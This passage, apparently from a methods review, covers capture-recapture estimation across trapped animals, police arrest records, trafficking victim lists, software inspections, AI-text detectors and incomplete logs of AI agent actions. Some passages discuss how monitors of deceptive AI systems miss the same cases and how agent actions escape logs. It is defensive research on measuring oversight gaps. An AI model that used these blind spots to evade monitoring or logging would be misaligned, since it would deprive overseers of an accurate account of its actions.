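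Surveys of many data sets can show which assumptions are often violated. Hammond and Anthony (2006), in *Mark–Recapture Estimates of Population Parameters for Selected Species of Small Mammals*, ran CAPTURE on 1,535 data sets from 33 species. In the larger data sets, individuals differed in catchability in every species. In the small ones, the program most often selected M0, which they attributed to the difficulty of detecting unequal catchability with few animals.

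They also found strong responses to capture in several species. Cottontails, northern flying squirrels, yellow-pine chipmunks, little pocket mice and prairie voles were trap-shy, meaning they avoided traps after being caught. The trap-happy species, which returned to traps, included deer mice, meadow voles, California voles, hispid cotton rats, eastern chipmunks and Great Basin pocket mice. Voles, chipmunks and pocket mice appear in both groups, so one species' response is a poor guide to another's, even among close relatives.

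Otis and colleagues describe deer mice in Colorado that were trap-happy, meaning that they were easier to catch after their first capture. Over six mornings, the daily catch rose from 16 to 38, while the number of new mice fell from 16 to 3. The traps caught 51 different mice. Judging by the first captures, a mouse that had not yet been caught had about a 0.3 chance of being caught each morning, compared with about 0.7 for a marked mouse. An analyst who assumed that marked and unmarked mice were equally easy to catch would conclude that the traps had caught virtually every mouse. The removal method, which uses only first captures, gives a population estimate of about 57.

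In Hammond and Anthony's survey, Mh gave significantly higher population estimates than M0, Mt and Mb. They thought the other three were probably biased downward. The rabbit and taxicab tests support that explanation, but the survey alone cannot confirm it, because Mh may itself overestimate. With moving observers, the jackknife estimated 471 taxicabs when there were 420.

### Movement, full traps and rare sightings

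John Boulanger and Charles Krebs looked for a physical cause of unequal catchability in hares on an island in the Yukon. They fenced off a peninsula, fitted 15 hares with radio collars and tracked them for 20 nights. They also trapped for 11 nights with about four traps for every hare. Hares that moved more were caught more often, with a correlation of 0.6 (Boulanger and Krebs 1996, *Robustness of capture-recapture estimators to sample biases in a cyclic snowshoe hare population*). As with the taxicabs, some individuals came across more traps. That correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation, and 15 hares are too few to measure it precisely.

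Boulanger and Krebs then simulated hare populations of 20 to 400 on a grid of 80 traps. Each trap could hold only one hare a night, so fewer traps were free as the population grew. Nearly every estimator then fell further below the true number. The exception was the jackknife, whose bias stayed almost constant when hares differed in catchability and the average was 0.23. A team that can investigate only a fixed number of suspicious cases a week would have the same problem, because its catch would level off even if the number of deceivers kept rising.

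CAPTURE's automatic choice of model made comparisons over time less reliable. The program usually chose M0 when hares were scarce and Mh when they were common. The two models' estimates could differ by nearly 20 per cent on identical data, so a change of model could look like population growth. Boulanger and Krebs advised biologists to use one estimator throughout and preferred the jackknife to Chao's method. Their preference is consistent with the taxicab results, because most taxicabs appeared only once in Chao's subsets, while many of the simulated hares were caught several times, which is when the jackknife works best. The simulation results also depend on assumptions about the hares' movements and the reach of each trap.

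Large cats are scarce and rarely pass a camera. Biologists identify individuals from photographs and treat each photograph as a capture. According to Doncaster, Harmsen and Foster (2010), in *Heterogeneous capture rates in low density populations and consequences for capture‐recapture analysis*, published studies often report catchabilities as low as 0.03. An animal with a 0.03 chance of capture on each occasion has a 54 per cent chance of escaping all 20 occasions in a survey of that length. In their simulations, large differences in catchability caused the jackknife estimator to give both underestimates and overestimates, so an analyst could not correct it by always raising the estimate. They recommended that every study publish how often each individual was caught, so that readers can judge the estimate.

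### Bold and cautious animals

Animals may also differ in whether they enter a trap they have found. In 2009 the biologists P. A. Biro and N. J. Dingemanse warned that lasting differences in temperament may bias samples of wild animals. If bold animals enter traps and cautious ones stay away, the capture record will consist mainly of bold animals.

This is hard to test because researchers usually have to catch an animal before they can assess its temperament. Brogi, Brivio and colleagues (2026), in *Shy or bold, all get caught*, note that most studies compare animals caught by different methods or examine which animals are recaptured. Both designs leave out animals that are never caught. Carter, Heinsohn and colleagues, in *Boldness, trappability and sampling bias in wild lizards*, avoided this problem by assessing the boldness of male Namibian rock agamas in the wild before trying to trap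 them. *Catch me if you can* (2021) cites this study as one of five in which risk-taking animals were easier to trap.

*Bias averted*, however, reports that grassland melomys, a native Australian rodent, had distinct personalities that did not affect their chance of detection. Michelangeli, Wong and Chapple (2016), in *It's a trap*, also concluded that sampling bias due to personality is not inevitable.

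The capture technique may explain some of the disagreement. A baited trap catches only animals that choose to enter, whereas a person with a net can also catch those that do not. Brogi and colleagues cite a study of sticklebacks in which hand nets caught fish with a wider range of boldness, while passive traps were biased towards bold and sociable ones. *Passive traps and sampling bias* (2021) found that the presence of other animals also affects trap entry, so catchability is not always a fixed trait. An investigator who waits for deceivers to take bait should likewise expect to catch mainly bold ones.

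Brogi and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between captured and uncaptured wild animals. They caught 27 adult chamois in the Italian Alps with tranquilliser darts or nets. At least two months later, they watched 25 of them alongside uncaptured chamois of the same sex in the same groups. Every three minutes they recorded what each animal was doing and whether it was near the centre of the group. The captured and uncaptured chamois ate, stood, rested and were near the centre about equally often. This is strong evidence that neither darting nor netting had selected animals by those behaviours.

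The study could easily have missed chamois that avoided open meadows and people, since they would have been hard both to catch and to observe. The shooters had to come within 30 to 40 metres of an animal to dart it, and females often fled before then. Partly for this reason, Brogi and colleagues darted only males. Because they made their comparison within each sex, they could not detect this difference between the sexes.

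*Experience-dependent shifts in behavioural decision-making following repeated captures in a wild mammal* (2026) found that the behaviour of wild mice differed with their history of capture. It acknowledges that its sample, the mice that entered the boxes, may represent only part of the range of behaviour in the population.

### The last survivors of eradication campaigns

An eradication campaign aims to remove every animal, so it eventually has to deal with individuals that an ordinary study would miss. On Waiheke Island in New Zealand, a network of 1,750 traps caught more than 250 stoats in five years, but a handful remained, according to Predator Free NZ's *Last stoat standing*. The operations manager, Frank Lepera, described the animals left after the first phase of trapping as wary and clever.

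Trapping produces this result even if no animal learns anything. If each capture is fatal in the running example of 200 easy and 800 hard individuals, five rounds of trapping leave about six of the easy group and 619 of the hard group. The hard group's share of the population rises from 80 to 99 per cent. A sixth round would catch about 34, three-quarters fewer than the 140 caught in the first, even though nearly two-thirds of the original population would still be alive.

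Experiments on stoats suggest that temperament contributes to such differences. Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute, tested how 28 stoats responded to various control devices, and no device "captured" them all. According to the Scimex news release *Shy stoats avoid tripping traps*, shy and inactive stoats were less likely to interact with any type of trap. Females were more cautious than males, which matches field catches, where males outnumber females. Their caution also matters for eradication, because almost all adult females are pregnant throughout the year and a few survivors can repopulate an area.

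The number of animals this cautious is harder to establish. Vattiato, Garvey and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising Control Device Luring Strategies for Invasive Predator Control*, estimated it for brushtail possums in a 120-hectare forest reserve, where a trapping campaign began with 66 kill traps and expanded to 105. A decline in catches that slows over time suggests that some possums are harder to catch than others. They simulated populations with different mixtures of more and less cautious possums and kept those whose catches over time resembled the real ones.

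The data best fit a population with a small group of very trappable possums and a larger trap-shy group. The average chance that a possum would interact with a trap it encountered in a night was 0.28 (interval 0.14 to 0.56). These estimates assume that the chance of interaction follows a beta distribution. Catches could also decline slowly because possums moved in from outside or because survivors learned to avoid traps, and catch totals alone cannot separate these causes. The field team therefore also used trail cameras and cards that possums chew, which do not require an animal to enter a trap. Both indicated that possum numbers had fallen substantially.

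Hess (2026), writing for Predator Free NZ, attributes trap avoidance to both temperament and experience. An animal may have hurt itself on a sharp wire at a trap entrance, or eaten enough poison to fall ill but not die. These incidents aren't recorded as captures, but they can make uncaught animals warier, so the removal estimate can be wrong even if every captured animal dies.

An animal that avoids one device may still respond to another. A stoat that had evaded capture for months entered a trap when researchers played the sounds of baby stoats, according to Predator Free NZ's *Stoat personalities*. In simulations by Vattiato and colleagues, using several lures at once reduced the possum population faster than using one lure or switching between them. They assumed that a possum's reluctance towards one lure was unrelated to its response to the others, and called this assumption optimistic.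 A possum that fears the trap itself might refuse every lure.

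## Counts of people who try not to be found

Offenders and people living in a country without permission know that somebody may be looking for them, so they are the closest studied case to a population of deliberate deceivers. Criminologists have used capture-recapture to estimate their numbers since at least 1981. They often have only one list, a police register, and work from how many times each person appears on it.

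### Estimating a population from repeated arrests

Police can arrest someone on any day, so the data do not divide into separate capture occasions. In the usual model, each person's number of arrests follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at an average rate, λ. Someone with a rate of λ arrests a year has a probability of e^−λ of not being arrested that year. If everyone has the same rate, researchers can estimate λ from the numbers of people arrested once, twice and so on, then estimate the population by dividing the number of people arrested by 1 − e^−λ.

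Van der Heijden, Bustami and colleagues (2003), in *Point and interval estimation of the population size*, applied this model to people living without permission in Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht in 1995. They used the records of 1,880 people whom the police had arrested but could not effectively expel, often because the person would not reveal a nationality or the home country would not cooperate. The police had arrested 1,645 of them once, 183 twice and 52 three or more times. If everyone had the same arrest rate, λ would be about 0.31, about 73 per cent of the population would have escaped arrest all year, and the total would be 7,080.

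Letting the rate depend on sex, age and nationality raised the estimate to 12,690, with a 95 per cent interval from 7,186 to 18,194. Much of the increase comes from groups with very few recaptures. The police had arrested 64 people from Surinam, only one of them twice, and the model estimated that 2,388 lived in the four cities. They had arrested 93 people from Turkey, three of them a second time, and the estimate was 1,740. These two groups make up a third of the total, and their estimates depend largely on the four people who were arrested again. A statistical test showed that rates still varied within the groups, so van der Heijden and colleagues called 12,690 an underestimate.

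In *Estimating the Number of Criminals*, Greene and Stollmack (1981) also found unequal arrest rates among adults arrested in Washington, D.C., in 1974 and 1975. A model that let rates differ between offenders fitted much better than a model with a single rate. In the better model, most offenders had a 0.63 chance of at least one arrest in five years, or an average of one arrest every five years. Because the fit was so good, Greene and Stollmack thought the data reflected differences between offenders much more than reactions to arrest or movement in and out of the population.

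A good fit is weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose a city has 10,000 offenders who average 0.1 arrests a year, and a first arrest makes each of them careful enough to halve that rate. In one year, the police would arrest about 930 of them exactly once and about 24 two or more times. In a city of 20,000 offenders who average 0.05 arrests a year and never change their behaviour, the figures would be about 950 and 24. The model fits both records well and gives an estimate close to 20,000 for either city.

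### Removal, lesson and warning

An arrest can remove a person from the population, teach that person to be more careful, or warn others. Each effect changes the estimate differently.

Removal makes the estimate too high, because someone who has left cannot be arrested again, and the lack of recaptures lowers the model's estimate of the arrest rate. In the Dutch records from 1995, 12.5 per cent of the people the police could not expel were arrested at least twice that year, compared with only 1.8 per cent of the 2,036 people they did expel, a few of whom had come back. The one-rate model would give about 48,500 for the expelled group alone, nearly seven times its estimate for the group that stayed.

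Van der Heijden and colleagues avoided this error by leaving out the expelled group, so their estimate covers only people the police could not expel. *Estimating the prevalence of male clients of prostitute women in Vancouver* (Roberts and Brewer, 2006) proposed another option, a model that allows for arrivals and departures. The removal estimate, which uses only first captures, would be of little use here because the police arrest such a small share of the population in a year that the number still to be caught hardly falls.

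If people become more careful after an arrest, the estimate is again too high. When arrests are rare and an arrest multiplies a person's later arrest rate by *k*, the one-rate estimate is roughly *N* / *k*, where *N* is the true number of people, so halving the rate doubles the estimate. If people also differ in their arrest rates, with coefficient of variation CV, the estimate is roughly *N* / (*k*(1 + CV²)). The two errors can then cancel, as they can with the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

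Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003), in *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*, considered this problem for illegal gun owners and drunk drivers in five Dutch police regions.

| | Illegal guns, 1998–1999 | Drunk driving, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested once | 2,561 | 8,877 |
| People arrested twice | 72 | 481 |
| People arrested more often | 5 | 61 |
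| Estimate with one rate for everyone | 44,201 | 78,710 |
| Estimate using personal characteristics | 62,722 | 113,771 |
| 95 per cent interval for the second estimate | 43,973 to 81,471 | 99,857 to 127,685 |

If the police confiscate a gun, its owner might carry a replacement less often or never buy one, which would make the estimate too high. The police might instead watch that person more closely, which would make the estimate too low. To find out whether police behaviour changed, the researchers read arrest reports and interviewed officers about a sample of people with at least two arrests. They concluded that any effect of such a change must be small. The police caught most drunk drivers by stopping everyone on a road. They caught many gun owners because the owners displayed the gun in public or committed another offence.

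They had no comparable information about how offenders changed their own behaviour. The test did not detect remaining differences in arrest rates in the gun data, but it had little power to do so because only five people had more than two arrests. It also would not detect that arrest had made everyone more careful, because the counts would still look like those from a Poisson model with a lower rate.

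As with the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, a warning that makes everyone equally careful causes no bias, because the Poisson model allows arrest rates to change during the year for reasons unrelated to a person's own arrests. If only the more cautious offenders react, the warning increases the differences between individuals and the estimate becomes too low.

Cannabis growers in Quebec are a possible example, since police pressure seems to have been one reason they moved from outdoor plots to indoor cultivation. *A Capture–Recapture Model to Estimate the Size of Criminal Populations* (Bouchard, 2007) estimated their number with Daniel Zelterman's version of the Poisson model. It calculates λ as 2*f*₂ / *f*₁, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of people arrested once and twice, because people never arrested probably resemble those rarely arrested. This makes the estimate less sensitive to a few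 offenders with many arrests. But if other people's arrests have driven some growers indoors, where the police almost never find them, even growers with a single arrest may be a poor guide to those never arrested.

Rossmo and Routledge (1990), in *Estimating the Size of Criminal Populations*, dealt with similar problems when they studied street prostitutes in Vancouver and fugitives who had moved there. Repeat encounters were rarer than expected, which suggested that people were reacting to police contact, and Rossmo and Routledge used other data to compensate. They saw a more basic problem in "cryptic criminals", a potentially large group that leaves little trace in police records. Only data collected independently of the police can help to count such a group.

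Criminals who are hard to catch are not necessarily minor ones. Blumstein and Cohen noted that assuming every offender has the same chance of arrest per crime overlooks a possible professional core who commit many crimes and are rarely caught.

### An estimate that fell by more than half

For more than two decades, the Dutch government has commissioned estimates of how many people live in the country without permission. *Schattingen illegaal in Nederland verblijvende vreemdelingen 2009* (van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Gils, 2011) estimated 97,145 for 2009, with an interval from 60,667 to 133,624. It used records of 4,330 people, nearly all of whom had been arrested or stopped only once.

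They handled expulsion by fitting the model only to people from outside Europe whom the authorities were not known to have removed. They then used the results to estimate how easily the police could have caught each expelled person, based on that person's sex, age, nationality and other characteristics. This let them include expelled people in the total without treating their absence as skill at hiding. For Europeans, many of whom might have been in the country only briefly, they assumed the same ratio of unseen to seen people as in the other two groups.

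But people whom the authorities did not expel often spent time in detention, where nobody could arrest them again. The 2009 model ignored this, and its developers said the result was probably an overestimate. In *Simulations recurrent events model*, Cruyff, van Gils and van der Heijden describe a model that subtracts the time in detention and gives a considerably lower estimate. The detention data were so hard to assemble that they could not easily judge their quality.

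Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Gils (2015), in *Schattingen illegaal in Nederland verblijvende vreemdelingen 2012*, recalculated the 2009 estimate of foreign nationals living illegally in the Netherlands as 41,835, with an interval from 20,654 to 63,015. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that some of the original data were unsuitable for capture-recapture.

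The original study combined a police register of 2,909 people with 1,441 people held by the military police after checks on travellers near the borders. Only 20 were in both. The new estimate used the police register alone. Someone passing a border checkpoint may be unlikely to pass it again that year, so the border records add many people with one capture and few with two. Leaving these records out reduced the number of people observed by a third and the estimate by 57 per cent.

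Statistical checks on the first estimate had not revealed this problem. In the group used to fit the model, the expected number of people with one arrest or stop was 2,278 and the actual number was 2,285. The test for remaining heterogeneity was not significant. Yet the revised estimate is below the lower end of the original confidence interval, which allowed for chance but not for a mistaken choice of data.

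The latest estimate, in *Schattingen onrechtmatig in Nederland verblijvende vreemdelingen medio 2018-2019 tot medio 2022-2023* (van der Heijden, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026), is 20,065 people in the year to June 2023, compared with 194,304 in 1997. They argue that the trend can be valid even if each figure is wrong, as long as the errors are similar from year to year. That seems reasonable for a constant error, such as one from a stable length of detention. It is less convincing for errors in identification. Failing to recognise someone arrested before raises the estimate, just as a lost mark does, and biometric identification has made such failures less likely. Part of the decline may therefore come from better matching.

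Most of the decline is probably real. The expansion of the European Union in 2004 and 2007 gave many Eastern Europeans the right to live in the Netherlands, and the number of people in the arrest data also fell, from about 14,100 to 3,000. But the estimate should also fall if investigators get better at recognising repeat offenders, even if the population does not shrink.

### Modern slavery and referrals between agencies

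Victims of human trafficking may also hide because they fear their exploiters or the police, and exploiters have strong reasons to hide them. Researchers usually estimate the number of victims by comparing lists from several organisations, a form of capture-recapture known as multiple systems estimation.

The best-known British figure is the statistician Bernard Silverman's 2014 estimate that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. The data came from a National Crime Agency strategic assessment, and the estimate was part of the preparation for the Modern Slavery Act 2015, as Silverman recounts in *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). Whitehead, Jackson, Balch and Francis called the estimate unreliable in a 2019 article. They were accused in a published response of misunderstanding the method, and they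 replied.

One reason to doubt such estimates is that agencies refer victims to each other, which increases the overlap between their lists without uncovering any new victims. Suppose there are 1,000 victims, of whom the police find 200 and a charity independently finds 100. About 20 are on both lists, so the two-list estimate is correctly 1,000. If the police then refer half of the other 180 people they found to the charity, the charity's list grows to 190 and the overlap to 110, and the estimate falls to 200 × 190 / 110, or about 345.

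Help from one agency can also keep a victim off another's list. If the charity finds its 100 victims first and moves half of them to a safe house that the police never visit, the police find 190 of the other 950 victims. Only ten of those are on the charity's list, and the estimate rises to 1,900.

An analyst can correct for referrals if each agency records how every case reached it. Deleting the 90 referred cases from the charity's list in the first example restores the estimate of 1,000. Without such records, a third list can help if the dependence between the first two lists is the same among people on the third list as among people missing from it.

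A joint operation could violate that assumption. Suppose the police, a charity and a local council each independently find a fifth of the 1,000 victims. Then 128 people are on each list alone, 32 are on each pair of lists only, and eight are on all three. The standard formula gives the correct estimate of 512 people on no list. If a joint raid finds eight of those 512 and all three organisations add them to their lists, the number on all three doubles to 16. The estimated number on no list also doubles, to 1,024, although the true number has fallen to 504. The estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,520.

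Two lists can be dependent even when they are compiled separately. Van der Heijden, de Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the size of hard-to-reach populations using capture-recapture methodology*, make this point about the International Labour Organization's estimate of 20.9 million victims of forced labour worldwide, for which two teams each collected reported cases. A case that many newspapers cover is easier for both teams to find than one in a single obscure report, so their lists will tend to overlap even if the teams never communicate. Van der Heijden and colleagues call it "a heroic assumption" that being on one of two lists of people is independent of being on the other.

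### Checking a total that nobody knows

Researchers can seldom compare these estimates with a true count. In *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation for the Quantification of Modern Slavery* (2021), Binette and Steorts use a partial substitute. They treat the people on one list as the whole population, so that its size is known, and then estimate that size from the other lists. A method that fails this test deserves little trust, but passing is weaker evidence because the chosen list, like the rabbit pen, contains only individuals whom somebody has already found.

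Another common check is to compare the estimate with one from a different source. Bouchard, for example, found that his estimate of cannabis growers was comparable to estimates of marijuana dealers in Quebec. This makes a very large error less likely, but the dealer figures were also estimates, not counts. If two methods rely on police records, people who are good at avoiding the police will be missing from both, and the estimates may agree because they share that error.

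Two methods gave very different Dutch estimates for the year to June 2018. The Poisson model gave 22,711 people, with an interval from 18,370 to 27,051. A two-list estimate gave more than 58,000, with an interval from 47,500 to about 74,000, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer. It compared the police register with records from the International Organization for Migration, which helps people return home. The police can no longer arrest people who have left with its help, which would reduce the overlap between the lists and could explain part of the difference. When van der Heijden and colleagues repeated the two-list method for the next five years, the results varied so much that the team moved them to an appendix of the 2026 report.

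Careful researchers often present their result as a lower bound. Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen did so for drunk drivers because their tests showed remaining differences in arrest rates, which make the estimate too low. But that reasoning holds only if an arrest does not reduce the chance of another, so a researcher who suspects that people learn from capture cannot safely call the result a minimum. The same kind of model probably gave an estimate of irregular residents that was too low for 1995 and too high for 2009.

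Even a valid lower bound may leave out the best hiders. The study of gun owners gives the example of someone who keeps a gun buried at home and has no chance of arrest. The study argues that this person poses no threat while the gun stays buried, so the police can reasonably limit their estimate to owners they might catch. That argument does not apply to an embezzler or a spy, who can do harm for years without being noticed.

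## Experiments on missed defects and unlogged AI actions

Software engineers use capture-recapture to estimate how many mistakes remain in a document or program. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and each inspector counts as a capture occasion. A defect that two of them report is a recapture. Defects are a simpler population than animals or offenders because nobody changes the document during the inspection, so the population is closed, and because a defect cannot react to being found. But some defects are much easier to notice than others, so inspections show how this heterogeneity affects the estimates when there is no response to capture.

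### Defects that inspectors missed

In the earliest version, Harlan Mills proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing and using the share that testers found to estimate the number of real ones. If a tester finds 40 of 50 planted defects and 40 real ones, the estimate is 50 real defects. This assumes that both kinds are equally easy to find, but John Musa and colleagues argued that planted defects are much easier to find. If the tester had found only 40 per cent of the real defects, there would be 100 of them. A company that tests its monitors on AI systems it has trained to deceive risks underestimating the number of real deceivers in the same way.

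Stephen Eick and colleagues first applied capture-recapture to inspections in 1992, using only real defects. They chose model Mt, which allows inspectors to differ in skill but treats all defects as equally easy to find. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so Eick's team asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but this is weak evidence because they knew nothing about the defects they had all missed.

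Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, compared capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects with known totals. They used four requirements documents, each in two versions, that software professionals had inspected at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The defects were real mistakes by the documents' writers, and those in the NASA documents had been found during later development. The researchers applied several estimators to every possible group of inspectors.

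The median estimates were consistently too low. With three inspectors, even the best estimator, the jackknife, had a median error of more than 27 per cent. With four or more, the models that let some defects be harder to find than others had median errors of 5 to 16 per cent. Chao's estimators were generally closest to the true number but were occasionally far too high, in the worst case about four times the true number. Briand and colleagues advised against using capture-recapture with fewer than four inspectors. They considered underestimates potentially more harmful than overestimates, because engineers who think few defects remain will stop inspecting too early.

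They left out the models in which capture changes behaviour. Those models depend on the order of the capture occasions, and inspectors who read the same document separately have no natural order. Monitors that examine an AI system's work at the same time have no natural order either.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also got underestimates when they had inspectors look for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text (*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*). They improved the estimates by grouping the mistakes by how many inspectors had found them and treating each group separately. This method needs a correction factor from past inspections, so it would help little with a population whose true size has never been known.

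Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the first ten years of research in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They found that most software studies had evaluated estimators, and that most of these recommended the jackknife for model Mh. Experience of using the estimates in practice was still lacking.

Researchers have recently used large language models in place of human inspectors. Caio Theodoro, in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites two examples from 2026. Daishiro Hirashima's VSAT estimates how completely a language model has audited a web application's security, treating each of several auditing methods as a capture occasion. Parit Kansal used language models as judges to count wrong labels in data. Kansal's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than the raw count.

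### Detectors that miss the same texts

Capture-recapture estimates from inspections are too low because different inspectors tend to overlook the same subtle defects. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in automatic detectors of AI-written web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, they estimated that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. On English pages they combined an open version of Pangram, which learned from labelled examples, with Binoculars, which uses language models to measure how predictable a text is.

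Their statistical model makes an assumption similar to one in capture-recapture, that among pages with AI text, one detector's success does not depend on the other's. They tested this on texts of known origin and found that the two detectors' misses had a correlation of 0.27 on RAID, a collection of texts from many language models, and 0.18 on AITDNA, a set of essays and scientific texts that people had mostly written together with a language model. Text length explained almost none of the correlation on RAID, which was still 0.26 among texts of similar length. The statistical model treats a page that neither detector flags as strong evidence of a human author, so these shared misses bias the estimate of AI text downward.

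Visokay and colleagues also tested Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the developer of the open version. It missed 36 per cent of the RAID texts that the open version missed, but only 4 per cent of those that the open version caught. They left Pangram 4 out of the model because its errors were too similar to the open version's, and suggested that the two products might share training data or a detection strategy.

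These detection rates show what would happen to a Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The table applies the formula to 1,000 AI-written texts like those in RAID.

| | Open Pangram and Binoculars | Open Pangram and Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first detector | 720 | 720 |
| Caught by the second detector | 727 | 870 |
| Caught by both | 577 | 691 |
| Estimated total (true number 1,000) | 907 | 907 |
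| Estimated number missed by both | 37 | 8 |
| True number missed by both | 130 | 101 |

Either pair gives a total only 9 per cent too low, but the estimated number missed is much further from the truth. Although Pangram 4 is the more sensitive detector, pairing it with its relative would give an estimate of eight missed texts when the true number was 101. A company estimating how many deceivers its monitors have missed should therefore be wary of monitors that share a developer, a method or training data.

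False alarms cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Visokay and colleagues ran the two detectors on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022 and treated every flag as a mistake, since language models had written very little of the web by then. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. Treating these flags as real captures would give an estimate of about 1.8 million AI-written pages, when the true number was close to zero. Independent false alarms behave like two random samples of the whole collection, so the formula estimates the collection's size. Capture-recapture therefore needs confirmed catches or a separate correction for false alarms.

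### Lists that contain different citations

Two detectors can also overlap too little because each finds what the other tends to miss. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe an example from their earlier work, which searched mathematics textbooks for citations of previous results by label and by name. A textbook author needs only one of these to cite a result, so a citation by label is less likely to include the name.

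Only 21.4 per cent of the citations found by label also appeared in the search by name. The two searches shared 409 citations, which gave an estimated total of 26,865. The negative dependence and false matches in the search by name pushed this estimate up, while differences in how easy the citations were to find pushed it down. The researchers had no true count to measure the net error against, so they treated the estimate only as a rough guide.

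Takamatsu and colleagues' 2026 study examined the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude released in November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Volunteers who were deleting parts that seemed unused sometimes deleted parts that other steps needed. The researchers took a random sample of 1,000 files and used the compiled proof to list all 74,660 cases in which a file used something from another file. A simple search of the source text found 14,704 apparent uses, of which 12,025 were correct.

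With these two lists, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 74,660 × 14,704 / 12,025, or about 91,300, which is 22 per cent too high. False matches raise the estimate because they add entries to one list but never to the overlap. The researchers point out that this follows from arithmetic. When one list is complete, the ratio of the estimate to the truth is exactly one divided by the share of correct entries on the other list, here 1 / 0.818, or 1.22. The experiment contributed a measurement of that share for realistic searches. In a more careful search, 87 per cent of the entries were correct, and the estimate was still 14 per cent too high.

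For the simple search, the usual 95 per cent interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930, far from the true number. The interval was narrow because the lists were so long that chance had little effect, and it did not account for false matches.

Some uses have no name in the source text because Lean creates them automatically. No text search can find these, however many searches the analyst compares, so they are like animals that no trap can catch. The careful search missed 40,949 of the 74,660 uses, but Takamatsu and colleagues had not yet established how many of the missed uses were impossible for any text search to find.

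### Counting actions from incomplete logs

Theodoro's five studies come closest to counting what AI systems conceal. Companies check what an AI agent did by reading its logs. Cryptographic methods can show that nobody has altered a log, but not that it is complete, because an action that was never logged leaves no gap. Theodoro asked whether the overlap between several incomplete logs could reveal how many actions were missing from all of them. The population consists of actions, not agents, where an action is a step that changes the agent's environment or sends data out of it.

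In the main experiment, two programs replayed sessions that Theodoro had recorded from AI agents working through lists of tasks. A ledger in the simulated environment counted every action, and the estimator had no access to it. The estimator used three other records:

- telemetry, in which the calling program records each call it makes
- the access log of the server that receives the call
- the end state, which is what has changed in the environment and what messages have gone out by the end of the run.

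Relay programs carried the telemetry and the access log to storage. During each run of about two minutes, a script shut down both relays together and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, and the logs lost whatever they would normally lose in such an outage. The end state did not show actions that later ones had overwritten or undone, which made up about two-fifths of the total. On average, 6.8 per cent of a run's actions were missing from all three records.

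The telemetry and the access log lost many of the same actions, so they could not serve as independent lists. Theodoro merged them into one list, of actions in either log, and used the end state as the other. The estimated number of actions on neither list is

(number only in the end state × number only in the logs) / number in both

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate in another form. It is also the estimate from a log-linear model in which the only dependence is between the two logs.

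The combined figures for 277 runs show how well the assumption held on average. The logs contained 76,617 actions. Of these, 46,294 also showed in the end state and 30,323 did not. The end state showed another 9,223 actions that both logs had lost. The formula estimates that 9,223 × 30,323 / 46,294, or 6,041, actions were on neither list. The true number was 6,252.

Theodoro calculated a separate estimate and 95 per cent interval for each run and widened the interval when the sessions in a run differed by more than chance would explain. The table compares this method with several others on runs of 316 to 353 actions.

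| Method | Runs in which the interval contained the true count (out of 277) | Median error, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and end state, widened interval | 269 | 3.9 |
| Logs and end state, ordinary interval | 250 | 4.0 |
| Telemetry and access log only | 10 | 50.7 |
| Gaps in the numbering of logged calls | 34 | 14.3 |
| Number of different actions in any record | 2 | 22.0 |
| Agent's own log, taken as complete | 0 | 62.0 |

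The last two methods give a single number without an interval, so the table shows how often that number was exactly right.

Including the end state made the estimate more accurate. Without it, the estimate depended on two logs that had failed at the same moment. Most of the actions that survived in one log also survived in the other, so the large overlap suggested that few were missing, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. It might have been better if the relays had failed at different times, which Theodoro did not test in the main condition.

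### How firm the main result is

Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 under rules fixed in advance, mostly because some calls ran late. The power log of the laptop that ran the experiment links most of the exclusions to periods when it was asleep or on battery, which suggests that the simulated outages did not cause them. The registered target was interval coverage convincingly at or above 90 per cent. The 269 successes in the remaining 277 runs met it, with a confidence interval for the coverage from 94.4 to 98.5 per cent. But if all 23 excluded runs count as failures, the result is 269 out of 300, and the confidence interval, from 85.7 to 92.6 per cent, does not settle whether coverage reaches 90 per cent.

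Counting all the excluded runs as failures is probably too harsh. Twenty of them left complete records, and when Theodoro later applied the estimator to those 20, the interval contained the true count in 19. That would make 288 successes in 300.

The runs were also not fully independent, because each drew 24 sessions from the same pool of 72. Theodoro could not rule out enough dependence to bring the lower limit below 90 per cent. Results could also differ in another workplace. The experiment used a single set-up, with sessions from two families of models, and Theodoro designed the mix of tasks, which determined how many actions the end state would hide.

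### When the lost actions are less visible

The method assumes that the actions missing from the logs are as visible in the end state as the others. Let *L* be the number of actions that both logs lost, *a* the share of these that the end state shows, and *b* the share it shows of all other actions. The error in the estimate is then exactly

*L* × (*a* − *b*) / *b*

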